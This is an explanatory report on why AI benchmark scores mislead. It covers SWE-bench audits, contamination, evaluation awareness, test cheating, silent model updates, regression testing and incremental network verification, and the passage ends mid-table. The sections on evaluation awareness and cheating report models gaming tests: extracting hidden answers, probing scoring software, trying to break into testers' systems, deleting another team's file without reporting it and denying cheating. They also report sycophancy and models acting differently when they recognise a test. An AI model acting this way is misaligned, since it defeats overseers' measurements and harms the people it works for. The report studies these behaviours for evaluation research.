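SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue (a report of a bug or a request for a feature) and the pull request that resolved it, which is a package of changes to the code and its tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading, which works like this:

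1. The grading program applies the model's change to the old code.
2. It runs tests that fail on the old code but should pass once the issue is fixed.
3. It runs regression tests, which passed before the fix, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.
4. The model passes the task only if every test passes.

The model has no access to the tests, so it can't tailor its code to them. But developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for other correct solutions.

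The original SWE-bench marked many correct solutions as failures. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. These became SWE-bench Verified, which developers then widely used when announcing new models.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82:

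| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| The tests check functions missing from the description | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

One task with overly specific tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called get_annotation. The tests import this function by name, but the name does not appear in the task description. If a model solves the problem with a function of a different name, the import fails and the tests stop before checking any diagrams.

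In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the tests cover more than the description. The function nthroot_mod finds each x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it missed the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 17 · 17, n = 5 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and a leave a remainder of 0, so 0 should be an answer. The pull request fixed this and two other issues in the function. The tests cover all three issues, though the task description mentions only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two.

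OpenAI's audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The true share for the whole benchmark could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. It should still be below 59.4%, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing.

The selection also made it very hard to find tests so lax that wrong fixes pass. Models will consistently pass a task with such tests, so it would never have entered the audit. The audited tasks were therefore likely to involve false failures rather than false passes.

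### Contamination

According to OpenAI, the faults made the 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

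One likely explanation is contamination, meaning that a model's training data contained a test's questions or answers. In a task from Django, a tool for building websites, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, which is later than the version it was supposed to be fixing.

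To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, correct fix and tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and could change its approach after each one. A judge model rated how much task-specific information appeared in each answer. Because GPT-5 had the solution and could have given it away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI's researchers then read the examples they published.

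All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions, but the published examples vary in strength as evidence of contamination. Gemini received only a task's identifier and reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers, which is hard to explain without contamination. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The hint gives away most of the fix, but the model also produced a check for a missing password, which was in the real fix and not in the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word, but from the old code that the fix deleted. The model could have learned the comment from any earlier copy of the project, so this example is weaker evidence that it had seen the solution.

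The probe can't measure how many points contamination adds to a score. A model may recite a fix when asked but not use it during the test, or benefit from a fix it can't recite. However, OpenAI reports evidence that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they had the extra information that the unfair tests required.

Benchmark authors can make contamination less likely by password-protecting their files or adding a canary string, which is unique text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. They can also write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI did this for GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, but describes the approach as resource-intensive.

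### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues at the company Scale AI (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) built it from 1,865 problems in 41 projects, aiming for tasks closer to those in large companies. The correct fixes average 107 lines of code across about four files, according to Scale Labs, and experts added missing details to vague issues to make the tasks solvable. When OpenAI probed SWE-Bench Pro for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified.

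On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks as well, as it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews:

- AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
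- Five experienced software engineers judged each task. They labelled 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates from these results that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The similar totals are encouraging, but the reviews were not fully independent, because both started from the same 286 tasks and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so both totals omit any broken tasks among those.

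Some tests were too strict, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. These faults cause false failures. Other tests checked too little of the requested feature (low coverage), so an incomplete fix could pass. The reviews differed most on these false passes. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review. An agent that studies why models failed may be less likely to notice a task that they passed but should have failed.

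The scores also suggest that many passes were suspect. The engineers left only 482 tasks without a "broken" label, so a model that scored 80.3% (587 passes) must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Even if it passed all of the roughly 69 broken tasks whose main problem was low coverage, at least about 36 of its passes were on tasks whose main problem should have made passing harder. The model may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered them from training or found them during the test.

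NIST uses "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent finds information during a test that the test's designers didn't intend it to have, and that it wouldn't have in the real setting. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason after finding that some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

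OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of collecting tasks from project histories. OpenAI has an interest in how benchmarks rank its models, so an independent audit would be valuable. Scale AI doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

### How faulty tests change a ranking

False failures lower a score and false passes raise it, so the total can look reasonable while the ranking is wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 70 sound tasks, 20 whose tests are too strict and 10 whose tests pass any attempt. Model A can solve 80% of each kind of task and model B 70%, but B was trained on the projects' later code and uses the function names the strict tests require. Only a quarter of A's correct solutions to the strict tasks use those names. B therefore scores 73% and A 70%, although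 A can solve more of the tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks really solved | 80 | 70 |
| Passes on sound tasks | 56 | 49 |
| Passes on overly strict tasks | 4 | 14 |
| Passes on lax tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Score | 70 | 73 |

Model B wins although it is worse at the work, and it would probably win again if the testers repeated the benchmark.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a benchmark without faulty tasks can give misleading results if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. It matters most in safety tests, because a model could follow the rules during the test and break them in real use.

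Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. In the tests, agents encountered a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use.

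Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the agents were told. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose changed their success rate substantially, and telling them a false one changed it substantially in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For example, a model that thinks it is in a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

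A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt the model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line had almost no effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. But the line also reveals that the test is about behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have been responding to the purpose of the test, as in OpenAI's experiment. The work took a couple of days and used one honeypot for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

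Developers now report evaluation awareness, a model's awareness of being tested, when they release a model, usually in a safety document called a system card. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state as well as its text. A judge model then scored each transcript of a behaviour test from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell whether the results make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

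OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that tests are becoming more misleading, so similar safety scores for Astra and its predecessor suggest that safety is getting worse. This follows only if evaluation awareness makes the newer model look better, and Hsu and Arnesen's results show that it doesn't always.

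According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. This drop is hard to interpret, because the newer model may have recognised fewer tests or may have recognised them without writing it down.

### Models that cheat on the task

An agent can also get a false pass by exploiting a weakness in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model reaches its goal through an action outside the task's scope or against the rules. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

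Cheating made one prominent result almost meaningless. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such runs:

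| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be wrong, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

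Cheating is also common in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an AI monitor to read the records of runs in which models had to break into a simulated system to find a hidden code. All five models tried to cheat, in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the scoring software. When a set-up error made one task impossible, the model kept trying and even ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

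The monitor can miss cases, so these rates are lower bounds on attempts. They don't measure how often models passed by cheating, because AISI also reviews the records by hand and, as far as it knows, has published no results that include a successful cheat. Simpler checks were unreliable. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

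The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

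| Model | Runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to sampling chance, but small differences mean much less. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats can't show what a model would do in a new scenario.

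The ranking also depends on the choice of scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same score here, but on honeypots that peralice helped develop, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which led peralice to suspect that it had mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps. The same could be true of GPT-6.2 Astra. It has the lowest cheating rate in the table and shows more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, but nobody has published an experiment that tests how much of the low rate is due to honesty and how much to recognizing Gray Swan's scenarios.

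### What benchmark authors should publish

*Measuring what Matters* makes eight recommendations and provides a checklist for people who design or interpret benchmarks. The recommendations include defining exactly what the benchmark is supposed to measure, preparing for contamination, analysing the errors models make and justifying the claim that the score measures the intended ability. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks reviewers of research papers to expect a similar justification for every benchmark, and warns that wide use is not evidence that a benchmark is valid. SWE-bench Verified, for example, was a standard part of model announcements for much of the 18 months between its release and its retirement.

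*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for public rankings: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For the pylint task, it would show readers that a model has to guess the name get_annotation to pass.

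A second score on a cleaner subset can have its own bias. Dropping the 82 flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified would remove known false failures but keep any task that models pass only because its tests are lax, so the new score could overstate the models' ability. To avoid this, auditors would have to review a random sample of tasks, including those that every model passes.

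## How updates make test results out of date

Even a well-audited benchmark score applies only to one version of a system in one setting, and versions change often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in its first year without changing its name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Anyone who relies on an old result needs to know what has changed since the test, because the type of change affects which results are still reliable.

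### What can change

| What changes | Example | A proof about the network | A measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer retrains the model | Doesn't apply to the new weights | Out of date |
| Instructions | The operator tells the model to keep its answers short | Still true, but only for the inputs it covers | Out of date |
| Tools and memory | An agent gets a search engine or loses its notes on earlier steps | Still true, but only for the inputs it covers | Out of date for tasks that use them |
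| Serving software | The provider stores numbers less precisely | Still true of the formula, but perhaps not of the running network | Possibly out of date |
| Inputs | New customers send longer tasks | Still true for every input in its set | Out of date |
| The world | A tax rate changes | Still true, but the property may now be the wrong one | Out of date, along with the answer key |

Failing results go out of date too. After retraining, a model may no longer fail on a known counterexample, so testers should try the counterexample again before reporting that the new version fails.

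New instructions can change a model's behaviour without any change to its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

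The effect of a distribution shift on a pass rate depends on how the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a coding model passes 90% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. If 80% of requests are short, its overall pass rate is 84%. If users come to trust the model with longer tasks and only 40% of requests are short, the rate falls to 72%. Testers who recorded results separately for short and long tasks can calculate the new rate without running more tests, but they can't do this for a kind of task that was missing from the test. OpenAI reports that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Researchers who monitor models sometimes use "distribution shift" to mean a change in a model's outputs rather than in the tasks it receives.

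The right answers can also change while the questions stay the same. If a test asks for a tax rate that has just risen from 20% to 22%, and nobody has updated the answer key, the test will wrongly pass a model that answers 20% and fail one that answers 22%.

### GPT-4 and prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked each model whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with instructions to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

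The test that led many people to conclude that GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics detected a change in behaviour, but it was not evidence of lost ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score 0%, although neither could tell primes from other numbers. When the paper tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime".

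*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that the 2024 journal version of the study reports a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, so the June result still looks like guessing, but the March result doesn't. The March version may have had some skill at recognising easy non-primes. The critics had left these out by excluding numbers with a factor below 30.

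A change in a model's behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing and passed fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, which had begun to put formatting marks around its code. The code inside the marks may have been as good as before, but a product that ran the whole answer as code would have stopped working.

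### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had done well in OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

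The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. The test also used ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on it.

Each change in the update had also looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

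### Faults that left the weights unchanged

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers because of faults in the software that served them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to how the servers shared the work.
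- A wrong setting sometimes gave very unlikely tokens a high probability. Some answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.
- New code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. The system sometimes discarded the most probable token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

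Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups didn't catch the faults. Anthropic says this was because the company had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing error would have been especially hard to see at first. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a score would have dropped by at most 0.8 points, well within the 3.5-point margin of error for a score of 80% on 500 tasks. Some users were also affected worse than the average showed, because a user whose request reached the wrong kind of server was likely to be sent there again.

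Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming agent, Claude Code, to three changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning, then introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and finally told the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. None of this affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the same models. A score measured through the API would have remained valid there but given the wrong impression of Claude Code.

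Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the 25-word limit. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public. It also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Records like these show how an agent behaves in real work, but the work may also have changed over the period.

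### Regression testing

Testers run the same tests on the old and new versions of a system to find out what an update has made worse. This is called regression testing, where a "regression" is a decline after an update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures. These tests run automatically whenever developers change the model, the prompts or the way the system searches its documents, or make a major update to the documents themselves.

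Comparing average scores isn't enough. Suppose two versions attempt the same 1,000 tasks:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 80% to 83%, but 30 of the 800 tasks that the old version got right now fail. Each of these failures is a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong. Here it is 30/800, or 3.75%.

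Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the 3-point rise has a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. With separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the margin would be 3.4 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, a woman teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students, each paying $15. The open model Qwen2.5 correctly calculated the weekly total as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which is the total for one weekday plus Saturday.

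Some apparent flips are run-to-run variation. If both versions pass a task 90% of the time, a single run of each has a 9% chance of showing the old version passing and the new one failing. A suite of 1,000 such tasks would show about 90 negative flips even though nothing had changed. With ten runs of each version, a fall from nine passes to three is much stronger evidence of a real change, because a gap that large between identical versions would occur only about 1% of the time.

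Cacioli ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The average score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, with Qwen3 doing reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. A change counted as reliable if the number of right answers out of ten differed by at least two. This threshold was lenient, because a question that both versions answer correctly half the time would meet it by chance in about half of all comparisons. But most of the changes were far too big to be noise. The median difference among questions that counted as changed was nine right answers out of ten.

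Much larger models show a similar pattern. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | Change in score | Questions that got reliably worse |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | +2.3 points | 5.0% |
| Omni-MATH hard (competition mathematics) | +7.3 points | 6.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 points | 8.3% |

A regression test that finds no significant drop doesn't necessarily show that the update is safe, so *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes three verdicts. An update fails if the drop is statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes if the drop isn't significant and the test had enough runs to detect one that mattered. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77% four times out of five takes about 2,300 independent runs of each version, using a one-sided test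 at the 5% level. With only 100 runs of each, the test would miss it about seven times out of eight.

Updating the grading model can also make a system appear to improve or decline. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, 6.7% of the judgements that matched human labels under Llama 3 no longer matched under Llama 3.1. With another prompt, the share was much higher for nearly all the model families. Testers comparing two versions of a system should therefore grade both with the same model, even if this means regrading the old outputs.

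Developers could keep the old version for requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu used signals such as the new model's confidence to try to predict which questions the old model had answered correctly but the new one would get wrong, then sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. In one case this recovered 29% of the lost correct answers and raised the score by 1.8 points. Other cases showed no clear gain, because using the old model also brought back mistakes that the new one had fixed. The best signal varied with the task and the update, so developers would have to test the method again for each update.

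### Detecting silent changes

Users can run a regression test after an update only if they know about it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of questions about applying rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name. The cause is unclear, and several of the study's other results also changed when the researchers repeated the tests six weeks later.

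A user can look for silent changes by comparing a model's token probabilities at two different times. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary from run to run even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers used a permutation test:

1. Collect ten responses at one time and ten later.
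2. Calculate each token's average log probability in both groups, then average the absolute differences between the groups. Call the result S.
3. Mix the 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the original. If this is rare, the model has probably changed.

The test works because, if nothing has changed, the original split is another random split. On 290 altered copies of five small models, the method had an AUC of 0.915. The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions gave an AUC of 0.878, but doing this every hour would cost $332 a year, compared with $0.14 for the single-letter method.

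Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider.) *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, tiny variations in the calculation decide which of the two appears. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, and then the same token appears every time.

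Suppose each of the two tokens normally appears half the time. Three samples from an unchanged model will all be the same token one time in four, so testing a single prompt would often give a false alarm. With five prompts, this would happen on all of them only about one time in 1,000. The researchers used five prompts with three samples each and achieved an AUC of 0.90 on altered copies of nine small models. The AUC was 0.87 for the smallest amount of further training, a single step. At a similar cost, the next-best method that used only output text reached 0.61.

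The detection rate depends on how many false alarms the tester accepts, so an AUC alone is not enough to determine it. With hourly checks, even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. When the researchers monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days, they therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different one twice the size. The 2025 study had found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, but none of the four providers contacted gave details.

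In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a method for detecting changes to a model by making five kinds of change to models they ran themselves. Each hourly check compared the model's short answers to 800 requests with its earlier answers. The next check detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and less precise weights, but lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. When the method raised an alarm about one live endpoint, the provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

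Users of a model with public weights can also compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the provider among several from the trusted copy. If the provider is running the same model as the copy, the ranks from many prompts should be evenly spread.

An alarm means the outputs have probably changed, but not necessarily for the worse, so users still need to run their regression tests. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A provider could recognise the monitoring requests and keep sending them to the old model. A check may also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a check of 15 requests would have had only about an 11% chance of including an affected request. Monitoring the API would not have revealed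 the 2026 faults in Claude Code.

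## Re-verifying a changed network at lower cost

Engineers who retrain a verified network have to run the verifier again. Incremental verification speeds up the new run by reusing records from the old proof, such as the range of values in each layer or the cases the verifier split the problem into.

This is not the same as assuming that the old proof still holds. Take the two-neuron network used earlier, and let w be the weight on x₁:

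y = ReLU(w·x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(w·x₁ − x₂).

With w = 1, the verifier proved that y stays below 2.5 for inputs between −1 and 1. If retraining raises w to 1.1, the largest output is 2.2 and the property still holds. If w rises to 1.3, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 is a counterexample because its output is 2.6. An engineer can't determine from the old proof which of these updates is safe, because the proof covers only w = 1.

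Differential verification, a related task, aims to prove that a new network behaves like the old one, for example after developers have pruned the old one by setting some weights to zero, as *Revisiting Differential Verification* describes. When w goes from 1 to 1.1, each neuron's output changes by at most 0.1, so y changes by at most 0.2. The new maximum is therefore at most 2 + 0.2 = 2.2, which proves the property for the new network. This proof depends on the old maximum being correct, because showing that two networks behave alike doesn't show that either is safe.

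### Stored layer bounds

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, were concerned with self-driving cars, whose developers keep adjusting the networks as the cars meet situations nobody planned for. Their method requires an old proof that recorded, for each layer, a set containing every output the layer can produce. Call these sets S₁, S₂ and so on. The verifier then checks the new weights one layer at a time:

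1. Every allowed input must give first-layer outputs inside S₁.
2. Every point in S₁ must give second-layer outputs inside S₂, and so on through the network.
3. Every point in the last stored set before the output must give an acceptable output.

If all the checks succeed, the new network has the property. Each check involves a single layer, and the checks can run at the same time on different processors.

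Interval arithmetic is too imprecise to prove the limit of 2.5 on the small network, so suppose the limit is 4.5. The old proof stores a range of 0 to 2 for each neuron's output, so y is at most 4. With w = 1.1, a neuron can output 2.1, so the first check fails. The verifier can repair the proof by widening the stored range to 0 to 2.1 and repeating the next check, which succeeds because y is now at most 4.2. In a deeper network, it would keep widening ranges until a layer's new range fitted inside its stored one. In the worst case none would fit, and the verifier might have to start again.

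A check can also cover several layers at once, which takes more work but can be more precise. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the network stays the same but the upper end of its input range rises from 1 to 1.1, while the lower end stays at −1. The stored upper limit for one second-layer neuron is 12. Interval arithmetic gives a new limit of 12.4, which is too high, but an exact calculation through both layers gives 6.2. The neuron therefore stays within its old range, and the rest of the old proof still applies.

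Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network used camera images to pick a point to steer towards. The verification tools of the time couldn't handle the whole network, so they verified only the layers after those that scan the image for patterns. They fine-tuned the network four times, and re-verifying it took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original time. The first saving was smaller because the original proof had been quick. These figures count only the slower of two checks that ran in parallel, so the total computation could have been up to twice as much. The property held after every update, so the experiment didn't test how quickly the method would handle an update that broke it.

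### Stored case splits

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the on-or-off cases from a branch-and-bound proof. IVAN starts with the final cases of the old proof and calculates a new bound for each one for the changed network.

The original search on the small network calculated five bounds and ended with three final cases. With w = 1.1, these cases give:

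| Case | Bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron off | 0.5(1.1x₁ − x₂) + 1.05 | 2.1 |
| First neuron on, second off | 1.1x₁ + x₂ | 2.1 |
| Both neurons on | 2.2x₁ | 2.2 |

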